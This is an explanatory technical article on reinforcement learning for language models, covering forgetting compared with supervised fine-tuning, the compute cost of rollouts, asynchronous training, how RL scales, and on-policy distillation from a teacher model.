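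Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with rewards of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always succeed. The proof assumes that the available policies form a convex set, which may not hold for large neural networks. It measures closeness by KL divergence averaged over samples from the new policy rather than the starting model. In the image experiment, this version predicted forgetting almost as well as the one averaged over the starting model's samples, with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

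Two further experiments suggest that RL reduces forgetting only through the responses it trains the model to give. In the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the model's existing predictions, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

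RL also differs from SFT in penalising wrong answers, so a separate experiment on the science questions tested the effect of that difference. A method that trained only on fresh correct samples behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which penalises wrong answers but uses stored text, behaved like SFT. The important factor was therefore training on the model's own current text.

### The same pattern in larger models, and a puzzle

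Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic game, again with verifiable rewards. SFT on responses from a 70-billion-parameter model caused much more forgetting than RL. Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference, except when they trained the Llama models to follow instructions.

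This is surprising because RL's objective would seem to make it more likely than SFT to abandon old abilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, explains that SFT minimises the forward KL, which averages over samples from the target, while RL minimises the reverse KL, which averages over the model's own samples. The forward KL is large if the model misses any common kind of target response, so it pushes the model to cover them all, whereas the reverse KL lets the model concentrate on one kind.

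Chen, Razin and colleagues studied forgetting with two bell curves, one representing old knowledge and the other a new task. They compared training with the reverse KL, which corresponds to RL, and the forward KL, which corresponds to supervised training. When the model could form only one curve, RL forgot more. By the time the model's curve overlapped 90% of the new one, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.70 with the reverse KL and 0.64 with the forward KL. When the model had two curves, the reverse KL moved one to the new task and barely changed the other, while the forward KL reduced the overlap with the old curve by 0.12. The second case is probably closer to practice because a language model has many kinds of response, but the bell curves are only an analogy.

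A result from Chen, Razin and colleagues is hard to reconcile with Shenfeld and colleagues' theory. They tried SFT on correct responses sampled from the starting model. According to the theory, the distribution of these responses is the closest successful one to the starting model, yet the training caused much more forgetting than RL for a similar gain on the new task. The model may have overfitted to a limited set of samples. Drawing fresh samples at the start of each pass reduced forgetting substantially. A learning rate ten times lower also reduced forgetting, but it reduced the gain on the new task too.

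RL can still cause forgetting. Ouyang and colleagues saw it in RLHF, where a learned reward may favour responses far from the starting model's. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows why a large shift on the new task damages unrelated abilities, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

### RL changes few token choices

Comparing models token by token shows in more detail how little RL changes. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba used a 32-billion-parameter model trained with verifiable rewards to generate solutions to competition problems. At each position, they compared its next-token probabilities with those of its base model, given the same prefix, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most $\log 2$.

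The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for a model trained with a conservative form of GRPO, and at more than 83% for one trained with DAPO, a variant that allows larger updates and has no KL penalty. This is partly because many tokens are nearly certain in any competent model, such as the digits of a sum the model has already computed. But that can't be the whole explanation, because SFT on the same base model changed the predictions at many more positions.

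A small share of tokens can determine whether a solution is correct, and even 2% of a 5,000-token solution is 100 tokens. The Qwen team let the base model write most of a solution and replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the RL model's choices. As they replaced more tokens, accuracy rose to the RL model's level. When they put a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the RL model's text, accuracy fell to the base model's level.

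The largest changes were most common near the start of a response, where a model often chooses its approach. They affected connecting words and reasoning terms more than numerals and operators. At these positions, RL mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already fairly likely under the base model. In the multiplication example, this might make "no" more likely after "17 × 20 = 360" while hardly affecting how the model multiplies.

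RL can alter much of the network even when it changes the model's predictions only slightly. Other researchers had reported that RL changes few of a model's weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to a low-precision number format that rounded small updates away. When they used higher precision, the updates were no longer sparse, and the model performed just as well.

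## What do rollouts cost?

RL's main advantages over SFT come from text that the model writes during training, which is slow to generate. Generating these rollouts usually takes most of the hardware time in an RL run. Each rollout yields little information, so a run needs a great many of them.

### Why generating a token takes longer than training on one

A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to generate a token and about six to train on one, because training also works backwards through the network to find how each parameter affected the loss.

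During a rollout, a graphics processor (GPU) spends most of its time reading the model's parameters from memory. It has to read all of them to compute a single token, and it can't start the next token until it has sampled the current one. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Two Nvidia A40 GPUs can together read about 1.4 terabytes a second, so reading the parameters takes at least 11 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds. Supervised training processes every position at once, so the GPU can use each parameter it reads for thousands of tokens.

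Generating many responses at once spreads the time spent reading the model's weights across all of them. In *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, Long Zhao, Qinghe Wang and colleagues (2026) timed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on eight A40 GPUs. With the model split across pairs of GPUs, adding one token to a single response took 15.4 milliseconds, while adding one to each of 128 responses took 24.4 milliseconds. The larger batch therefore produced about 80 times as many tokens per second, partly because it kept all eight GPUs busy.

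Batching helps less as responses get longer. To avoid reprocessing the whole prefix for every new token, the software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache, and each response needs its own. For this Llama model, the cache for a 16,000-token response is about 2 gigabytes, so generating eight such responses together requires reading as much cache data as parameter data.

*Libra* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of length with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. It used 32 GPUs for rollouts and 16 for training, so the last column below converts the times into GPU time.

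| Response length | Rollout time | Training time | GPU time for rollouts, relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 30 s | 135 s | 0.4 |
| 32,000 tokens | 2,850 s | 527 s | 10.8 |

Rollouts can take less time than updates when responses are short, as in summarization, but they take up most of the training time when a model writes out long reasoning. The balance can also shift within a run. In one of Chen, Tan and colleagues' experiments, the average response length grew from about 2,500 to 11,500 tokens during training, and rollouts gradually came to take longer than updates.

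### Waiting for the longest response

Each RL step generates responses, scores them and updates the model. Scoring is usually quick. A reward model processes each finished response in one parallel pass, and so does the reference model if there is a KL penalty. Checking a mathematical answer takes almost no time, though running a program's tests can take longer. After the update, the system copies the new parameters to the generation software for the next step.

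Long Zhao and colleagues found that generation took 64% to 82% of each step, with a larger share when the limit on response length was higher. They call their procedure RLHF, a term systems engineers often use for any loop of this kind, but their prompts were mathematics problems. *EfficientRollout* (2026) similarly reports 58% to 71% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In *TAILROLL* (2026), which rewarded exact matches with the right answer, rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens took 1,946 seconds of a 3,135-second step, or 62%.

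Much of this time is spent waiting. In synchronous training, the simplest arrangement, the update can't start until the last response is complete. In the *EfficientRollout* measurements, half of the responses were complete after 13 seconds and 99% after 30, but the last one took 88. *BatchGen* (2026) describes runs with 256 responses per step in which the last eight or fewer took up 30% to 80% of the rollout time.

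In Long Zhao and colleagues' data, 2.2% of responses ran past 16,000 tokens, so a batch of 128 has a 94% chance of including at least one. The GPUs worked on a single remaining response for 46% to 82% of the generation time. Each GPU's arithmetic throughput fell by a factor of more than 100 between the start and end of generation.

Engineers can shorten the wait by splitting the model across more GPUs as the batch empties. Each GPU then reads fewer parameters per token, which speeds up a lone response, but the GPUs also have to exchange more data, which slows a full batch. Long Zhao and colleagues switched from one layout to the other during generation and cut the time per step by up to 27%. *TAILROLL* achieved a 22% cut with different techniques. Even with these savings, generation still takes the largest share of the time.

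### Training on slightly old rollouts

Asynchronous training runs generation and updates on separate GPUs so that neither has to wait for the other. Generation continues during updates, so the model trains on rollouts from an older version of itself. The number of updates between the two versions is called staleness, or policy lag.

Stale text is off-policy, and the usual correction weights each token by the ratio

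$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ is the version that wrote it. If the current model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the older version gave it 0.2, the token counts half. An exact correction for a whole response would multiply the ratios of all its tokens. Even if each ratio were only 1.01, the product over 1,000 tokens would be about 21,000, and one rollout could dominate the update. Developers therefore usually apply the ratios token by token and cap them, which leaves some bias.

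*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared two asynchronous methods on mathematics with verifiable rewards. In one, the generators write a large batch of responses and the trainers make several updates from it. In the other, PipelineRL, the trainers send new parameters to the generators after every update. The generators use them to continue half-written responses, so the end of a response may come from a newer model than its beginning. The two methods levelled off at similar success rates, but PipelineRL reached that level with less compute because its GPUs were idle less often. It worked best when the trainers could run up to eight updates ahead of the generators.

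*GAC* (2026) reports much worse results. Its synchronous run was stable, but training collapsed around step 220 with a staleness of 8, step 150 with 16 and step 130 with 32, and none of those runs recovered. Different learning rates, which set the size of each update, could explain part of the conflict. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) finds that the boundary between stable and unstable runs lies at a roughly constant product of staleness and learning rate. By that rule, a run with four times the staleness needs a quarter of the learning rate. A lower rate can also merely postpone the collapse, so a short test run may miss it. The results may also differ because Khatri and colleagues capped the ratios in a way that made training more robust.

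Mild staleness also has a drawback, since a larger lag slowed early training in the mathematics experiments of *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026). The paper distinguishes lag that builds up while the model is writing a response from lag that builds up while the finished response waits for the trainers. The first kind is worst for long responses, so a rule that discards stale rollouts will tend to discard the longest ones, which may well include attempts in which the model made an error and recovered.

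Even fresh rollouts can be slightly off-policy, because the generation and training software round numbers differently. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer more precisely in both, their estimate of the success rate with unlimited training rose from 52% to 61%.

### Agents also wait for their tools

When an agent calls a tool, such as a browser or a program's test suite, the call can take several seconds, during which the GPU does no work for that rollout. The framework in *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) therefore runs many rollouts at once, so that some are generating while others wait.

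Overlapping episodes creates a memory problem because an episode that is waiting for a tool still needs its KV cache. If the software deletes the cache to make room for other episodes, it must recompute the cache when the tool responds. *VenusRL* (2026) describes systems that get stuck in a cycle of deleting and recomputing. *BunshinRL* (2026) proposes reusing the results of tool calls that many rollouts share. This is safe only if the task, the files and all the earlier calls match, since the same command can give a different result after an edit.

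*PEARL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on software repairs from SWE-bench. Rollouts took 82% of the running time, even though they had four times as many GPUs as the updates. Asynchronous training doesn't remove such an imbalance, because the updates still have to wait for rollouts.

Agent episodes also vary in length. The slowest in *Heddle* (2026) took more than four times as long as the median. On a set of programming tasks, Chen, Tan and colleagues found that the longest 10% of episodes took up more than half of the rollout time. They trace much of the variation to failed tool calls, which lead the model to diagnose the problem and try again. One repair needed 8 tool calls and about 7,400 tokens. Two other episodes with failed calls ran for 46 and 50 calls before reaching the 41,000-token limit. Harder tasks may cause both the failures and the length, so the failed calls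 may not be the only cause of the longer episodes. Either way, episodes in which an agent is trying to recover from errors tend to be among the most compute-intensive to generate.

### How much does one rollout teach?

A blog post, *Bits per sample*, compares the two kinds of training by how much information each example can provide. If a model gives the right answer a probability of $p$, a demonstration of that answer provides $-\log_2 p$ bits. A pass-or-fail reward for the model's own attempt provides at most

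$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. At a success rate of 1%, the demonstration is worth 6.6 bits and the reward 0.08, because the model nearly always fails and one more failure is no surprise. The reward reaches its maximum of one bit when the model succeeds half the time.

Group-based methods such as GRPO learn only from groups in which some rollouts succeed and others fail. If each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts has both successes and failures with probability $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$.

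| Success rate | Bits per rollout, at most | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 1 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 8% | 47% |

With groups of eight and a success rate of 1%, the model has to write about 100 rollouts on average to get one group that contains both successes and failures. At 50%, it needs about eight.

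The rarity of mixed groups also makes training uneven. Most prompts have no effect on the update, but occasionally one lucky response has a large effect, whether or not its reasoning was sound. A single success among eight rollouts has an advantage of 2.65, while each failure has −0.38.

Developers try to keep the success rate in the middle of the table by choosing problems of suitable difficulty. Khatri and colleagues left unanimous groups out of the update and permanently dropped problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time. Each change raised their estimate of where performance would plateau. Leaving out a unanimous group doesn't recover the compute used to generate it. DAPO samples more prompts until the batch is full, which keeps the updates informative but requires more generation.

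Wasted groups are mainly a problem for verifiable rewards. In RLHF, the reward model scores each response on a continuous scale, so ties are rare and nearly every group produces an update. This isn't always an advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If eight responses are equally good and their scores differ only by noise, the division enlarges the noise to the size of a real difference.

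The gap between the methods looks even wider per token. Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that a model gains about 3 bits of information per token for most of pretraining. A reasoning model gains less than one bit from a rollout of 10,000 tokens or more, which is at least 30,000 times less per token. For agent tasks that take a million tokens, the difference is in the millions.

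These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, as Ord acknowledges, and not all bits are equally useful. Most of the information in pretraining text is about details such as the exact wording of somebody's comment, whereas a reward is always about success at the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, uses this point to explain why RL can bring large gains in as few as ten steps. Ten steps provide at most 7,680 bits, or less than a kilobyte, at the batch size of 768 rollouts that Khatri and colleagues used in many of their experiments. That is far too little to teach a language, but it may be enough to select among things the model can already do. The evidence that RL changes few of a model's token choices fits this explanation.

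### Total compute

RL for the largest InstructGPT model used about 12 times as much compute as SFT, but only about 1.6% as much as pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for RL with a learned reward, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day.

Verifiable rewards led developers to use much more compute for RL. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between two of its reasoning models, o1 and o3. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining on its model Grok 4. Leading developers rarely publish such figures, so RL's share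 of training compute in other models is uncertain.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance depends on RL compute. They fitted the success rate $R_C$ after compute $C$ to an S-shaped curve,

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises. A run reaches half of the possible gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$. If $B=2$, it reaches 90% of the gain with three times that compute and 99% with ten times.

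For an 8-billion-parameter model, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Most changes to the training recipe affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling, but a few raised the ceiling. Longer responses, for example, slowed early training but led to a higher final success rate. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth as much RL compute, so starting with a better model can save many rollouts.

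In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used small chess-playing models to study how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. They pretrained the models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out analysis and then used RL with a reward for solving puzzles. As the total budget for their 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%. With a small budget, extra RL did not make up for the weaker starting model that came from stopping pretraining early. With a larger budget, further pretraining brought less and less improvement, so a larger share of the compute was better used for RL.

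These shares apply to a single attempt at each puzzle. With 16 attempts, additional pretraining was often the better use of compute. Shen, Li and colleagues counted arithmetic operations rather than hours. Generation uses hardware less efficiently than pretraining, so the best division of a budget in GPU-hours or money could differ.

### Does RL scale poorly?

Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL with verifiable rewards is a poor way to turn more compute into better models. The argument starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, letting the model write about 100 times as much at test time raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart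 for o1 and o3 showed a similar slope, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

Ord also compares RL with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that 100 times more pretraining, about the step from one GPT generation to the next, improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more computation at test time. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as test-time computation, the same improvement would take a million times more RL.

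Early increases in RL compute added little to the cost of training because RL started from almost nothing. If a tenfold increase takes RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concludes that inexpensive gains from RL will soon run out, and that further progress will depend on letting models write more for each question, which users pay for with every question they ask.

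Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that much of RL's benefit comes from longer reasoning, but doubts the factor of 10,000. Ord read the slopes off a few points on charts with little detail, and the slope also depends on the algorithm. Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as steeply as ordinary GRPO, though with much less compute than OpenAI used. Test-time costs also fall quickly. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, cost roughly a third as much in December 2025 as in April.

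*How well does RL scale* (2025), an online discussion of Ord's essay, contains other objections. One commenter argued that RL raises the level at which extra test-time computation stops helping, so the trained model can reach some results that the earlier model could not, however long its responses. Ord replied that users would still have to pay for the longer responses, which is true but doesn't undermine the objection.

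Another commenter pointed out that low information per token can't by itself explain a shallow slope. If RL needs 10,000 times more compute at every stage, its curve on a logarithmic scale moves to the right but stays just as steep. The slope falls only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on, and one reason it might is that rollouts get longer. Ord noted in reply that the responses of DeepSeek's R1-Zero had grown steadily during training, from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps $n$, total compute grows as $n^2$, so 100 times the compute buys only 10 times as many steps. More generally, if length grows as $n^k$, then

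$$C\propto n^{k+1}\quad\text{and}\quad \log n=\frac{\log C}{k+1}+\text{constant}.$$

If $k=1$ and performance improves with the logarithm of the number of steps, it improves half as fast with the logarithm of compute. The commenter who raised the objection guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many factors of ten as pretraining, rather than Ord's three times.

If this explanation is right, developers can partly control the slope by limiting the length of rollouts or scoring them before they finish. The figure of 10,000 is best read as describing OpenAI's early reasoning models. Models have improved rapidly since then, but without training curves for the newer ones, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from RL.

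### What people have to supply

Demonstrations need the most human work per example, because a person has to know how to write a good response and then write it in full. For a comparison, a person only has to read the responses and recognise the better one. If a demonstration takes 20 minutes and a comparison takes four, 1,000 hours of work produce 3,000 demonstrations or 15,000 comparisons.

A comparison contains little information, however. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, but there are only $9!$ possible rankings, so the ranking contains at most 18.5 bits. Errors reduce this further. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If all their disagreements were random mistakes about a shared preference, each judgment would be right 84% of the time, and a single comparison would provide about 0.36 bits.

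Human comparisons can be reused, because one reward model trained on them can score any number of rollouts. But a developer who trains for a long time still has to pay for new comparisons as the policy changes.

The work needed to build a checker depends on the task. Mathematics takes little work where problems with known answers already exist. Khatri and colleagues trained on about 52,000 such problems, and with 16 rollouts per problem, a single pass gives 832,000 scored responses. Shen, Li and colleagues took their puzzles and solutions from a public chess website. Agent tasks need more engineering because each one requires a resettable environment and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. Mistakes in that program waste rollouts. For example, it may reject a response with correct reasoning because the answer is in the wrong format.

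While RL runs were small, adding compute was cheaper than building more tasks. That changes as the compute bill grows, and several people who replied to Ord expect developers to improve RL's results by investing in better and more varied tasks. Developers can also save on rollouts by replacing the reward with a teacher model's feedback on every token. In the Qwen team's comparison, which Thinking Machines cites, this took about a tenth of the GPU-hours of RL.

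## Can a per-token loss replace the reward?

On-policy distillation replaces the reward with feedback from a stronger teacher model on every token the student model writes. With a suitable teacher, a small model can learn more this way than from RL, with a fraction of the compute. But the best teachers were usually trained with a reward themselves, and their feedback is less reliable on text they would never have written.

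### How one divergence splits into tokens

Suppose the aim is for the student $\pi_\theta$ to write whole responses with the same probabilities as the teacher $\pi_T$. The reverse KL measures how far apart they are:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_T(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The probability of a response is a product over positions, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over positions. Averaging over the possible tokens at each position, with the prefix held fixed, turns each term of the sum into a KL divergence between two next-token distributions:

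$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

This is the chain rule for KL divergence, and it is exact. A loss computed token by token can therefore match the distribution of entire responses, although nothing ever scores a response as a whole. The formula still needs prefixes, and here the student has to write them. The forward KL swaps the two models, so its prefixes come from the teacher:

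$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

This is the divergence that SFT on the teacher's responses minimises.

The source of the prefixes strongly affects recovery from errors. Suppose that after "17 × 20 =" the student writes 340 with probability 0.6 and 360 with probability 0.4, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. After 360, the student corrects itself with probability 0.1 and the teacher with probability 0.8. The two models' probabilities are the same everywhere else.

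| | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the prefixes | Student | Teacher |
| Divergence after "17 × 20 =" | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| Divergence after "17 × 20 = 360" | 1.15 | 1.36 |
| Probability of reaching 360 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.63 | 0.47 |
| Share of the total that comes from the prefix with 360 | 28% | 3% |

The student has much to learn about what to write after the mistaken 360, but the forward KL gives this very little weight because the teacher rarely makes that mistake.

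In practice, developers choose the source of the prefixes and the direction of the per-token divergence separately. Several methods train on the student's prefixes but use the forward KL at each position. The total then equals neither whole-response divergence, but it still reaches zero only when the two models agree on the prefixes the student visits.

Most implementations also simplify the gradient. The student's choice of a token affects which prefixes come later, so the exact gradient of the reverse KL would penalize the token 360 for later disagreements with the teacher as well as the disagreement at that token. Thinking Machines omits the later disagreements and found no benefit from including them. Even without them, the teacher's low probability for 360 steers the student away from it.

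### From DAgger to on-policy distillation

In DAgger, the expert shows what to do in the states the learner reaches, and the loss grows only in proportion to sequence length if the expert can recover from mistakes. Distillation of language models began without this step. In a 2016 method by Kim and Rush, the student imitated complete responses from the teacher. Two methods from 2023 moved to the student's own text, as Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) recount in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*. MiniLLM minimises the reverse KL, and Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD) trains on a mixture of responses from the student and the teacher.

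The Qwen team used on-policy distillation for its Qwen3 models in 2025, and Thinking Machines published a replication that October. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of MiMo, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 now use it too, alongside SFT and RL.

The usual algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The student samples responses to a batch of prompts.
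2. The teacher reads each response in a single parallel pass, which yields its probability for every token.
3. Each token receives the advantage $\log(q/p)$, where $q$ is the teacher's probability for that token and $p$ is the student's.
4. A policy-gradient update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

On-policy distillation uses the same loop as RL but gets its advantages from a teacher model instead of a reward. Thinking Machines points out that code for RL with a KL penalty needs only a one-line change to replace the reference model with the teacher. The teacher never has to generate text, and it can score incomplete responses. The teacher and student must use the same tokenizer.

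The advantage is computed only from the token that the student sampled. Its average over the student's possible choices is minus the KL divergence at that position, so a single token gives a noisy but unbiased estimate. The software can instead compare the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which takes far more memory, or for the student's $k$ most likely tokens. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that on three mathematics tests, one sampled token worked about as well as the 4 to 64 most likely tokens, and only $k=1$, which always uses the single most likely token, did clearly worse.

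With the probabilities from the example above, plus some invented ones for the later tokens, the rollout "17 × 20 = 360, 17 × 4 = 68, 360 + 68 = 428" receives these advantages:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0.40 | 0.01 | −3.69 |
| 17, which continues without a correction | 0.90 | 0.20 | −1.50 |
| 68 | 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| 428 | 0.95 | 0.98 | +0.03 |

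GRPO gave every token in this rollout the same advantage of −1. The per-token loss penalizes the wrong product and the missing correction, but not 428, because it is the right sum for its prefix. Thinking Machines shows the same pattern in a real response to a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the misleading steps, but not to the wrong answer at the end, which followed predictably from them.

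If another rollout writes "no" after 360, that token has an advantage of +2.08, whether or not the rollout later reaches 408. A loss over the whole vocabulary can teach the correction even when no rollout contains it, which RL cannot do. But the reverse KL teaches it only weakly if the student assigns "no" a probability near zero, because its gradient for each token is proportional to the student's probability of that token. The forward KL does not have this weakness, which is one reason developers usually run SFT on the teacher's responses first.

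### How much cheaper is it than RL?

The best-known comparison of compute comes from the Qwen3 technical report. The Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on a teacher's responses and continued training it with either RL or on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines reproduces the results on AIME'24 (competition problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
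|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from the teacher's responses | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

A program can check the answers in both tests, so this is evidence about tasks that suit a verifiable reward, not about RLHF. The 1,800 GPU-hours also exclude the teacher's training, which included RL. A developer saves about 90% if they already have a teacher or can download one, but may save nothing if they have to train one for a single student.

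Thinking Machines tried to reach a similar result with public data. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base by supervised fine-tuning on 400,000 responses from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and the trained model scored 60% on AIME'24. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps.

Thinking Machines reports that distillation takes 9 to 30 times less compute than more SFT would; the comparison is not with RL. The SFT figure is an extrapolation. Accuracy had been rising with the logarithm of the number of examples, and extending that line suggests that SFT would reach 70% after about 2 million examples. The extra SFT would take $1.5\times10^{21}$ operations, while distillation took $1.7\times10^{20}$, including the teacher's scoring. That gives the factor of 9, which applies if the SFT responses already exist. If the teacher has to generate them, the factor is 30.

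Both factors exclude the first 400,000 examples, which both routes need. Including them reduces the savings to about 3.4 and 4.4 times for a developer who starts from the base model. The extrapolation is plausible, since DeepSeek trained a model of the same size to 86% by distilling from stored responses, although it did not publish the number of prompts.

Thinking Machines also compared on-policy distillation with RL directly. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics problems for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps. It could also learn from shorter responses and smaller batches, so Thinking Machines estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute overall. Distillation was the easier task, however, because the copy only had to imitate a policy that RL had already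 found. Thinking Machines makes the same point, and suggests that RL spends most of its compute searching for a good strategy rather than learning it.

### Training on a single prompt

Thinking Machines then repeated the distillation with just one prompt, a calculus problem about a limit. The student wrote 256 responses to it at each of 20 training steps and roughly matched the teacher on AIME'24. RL on a single prompt often teaches a model to memorise the answer, but here the student was learning the teacher's probabilities at every position in 5,120 responses, and few of those probabilities depend on the answer.

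Fu and colleagues studied this effect in more detail, using a 1.5-billion-parameter student and a teacher derived from the same model by RL. After 300 steps of training on one problem, the student averaged 68.5% on three mathematics tests, compared with 69.8% after training on 17,000 problems. By step 1,000, the averages were 68.4% and 72.1%. In separate experiments on programming, instruction following and tool use, training on one prompt closed between 64% and 73% of the gap between student and teacher.

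Over 1,000 steps on the same single problem, distillation improved the student's test results more than twice as much as RL did. Once the student solved the problem on nearly every attempt, the reward provided no further training signal. Distillation also worked as well on a problem the student never solved as on one it always solved, though neither would have given GRPO a training signal.

To explain the result, Fu and colleagues measured state coverage. They represented each prefix by the teacher's internal activations, grouped the prefixes from full training into 200 clusters, and counted how many clusters the rollouts from a smaller set of problems reached. Rollouts from one problem reached 71.5% of the clusters, and rollouts from sixteen varied problems reached 98.9%. Training on those sixteen problems matched the accuracy of full training.

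This measure is much looser than counting prefixes, since a single prefix is enough to reach a cluster. It suggests that long reasoning about one problem passes through most kinds of situation that arise in other problems. Unrelated chat messages and templates that stated no problem worked nearly as well as real problems. The student probably learns a general way of reasoning more than any mathematics, and it would still have to get missing facts from elsewhere.

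The student learned slowly no matter how many problems it saw. Each update closed a smaller share of the remaining gap than the previous one, and the student needed hundreds of steps to learn even from a fixed set of prefixes.

### Are fresh rollouts necessary?

If a student can learn from a fixed set of prefixes for so long, a developer might generate the rollouts once and reuse them. Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD*, sampled one response to each prompt from the student after SFT and stored the teacher's probabilities for its tokens, so training needed neither new rollouts nor the teacher. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher and Qwen3-8B-Base as the student, the student's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 63.7% to 69.9%. Ordinary on-policy distillation reached 68.5% and took 120 GPU-hours, compared with 30 for the whole Lightning OPD procedure.

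This is technically off-policy training, but the stored text contains the student's own mistakes from the start of the run. That text remains useful because the student changes little during distillation. Wu, Han and Cai prove that stored and fresh text give the same gradient at the start, and that an upper bound on the difference between the two gradients grows as the student moves away from its starting point.

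The method works well only if the teacher that supplies the probabilities also wrote the responses used for SFT. When Qwen3-32B wrote the responses and QwQ-32B supplied the probabilities, accuracy was 6.8 points lower than when Qwen3-32B did both. Ordinary on-policy distillation lost 3.7 points from the same mismatch. The Thinking Machines replication had this kind of mismatch, so its results may understate what the method can do.

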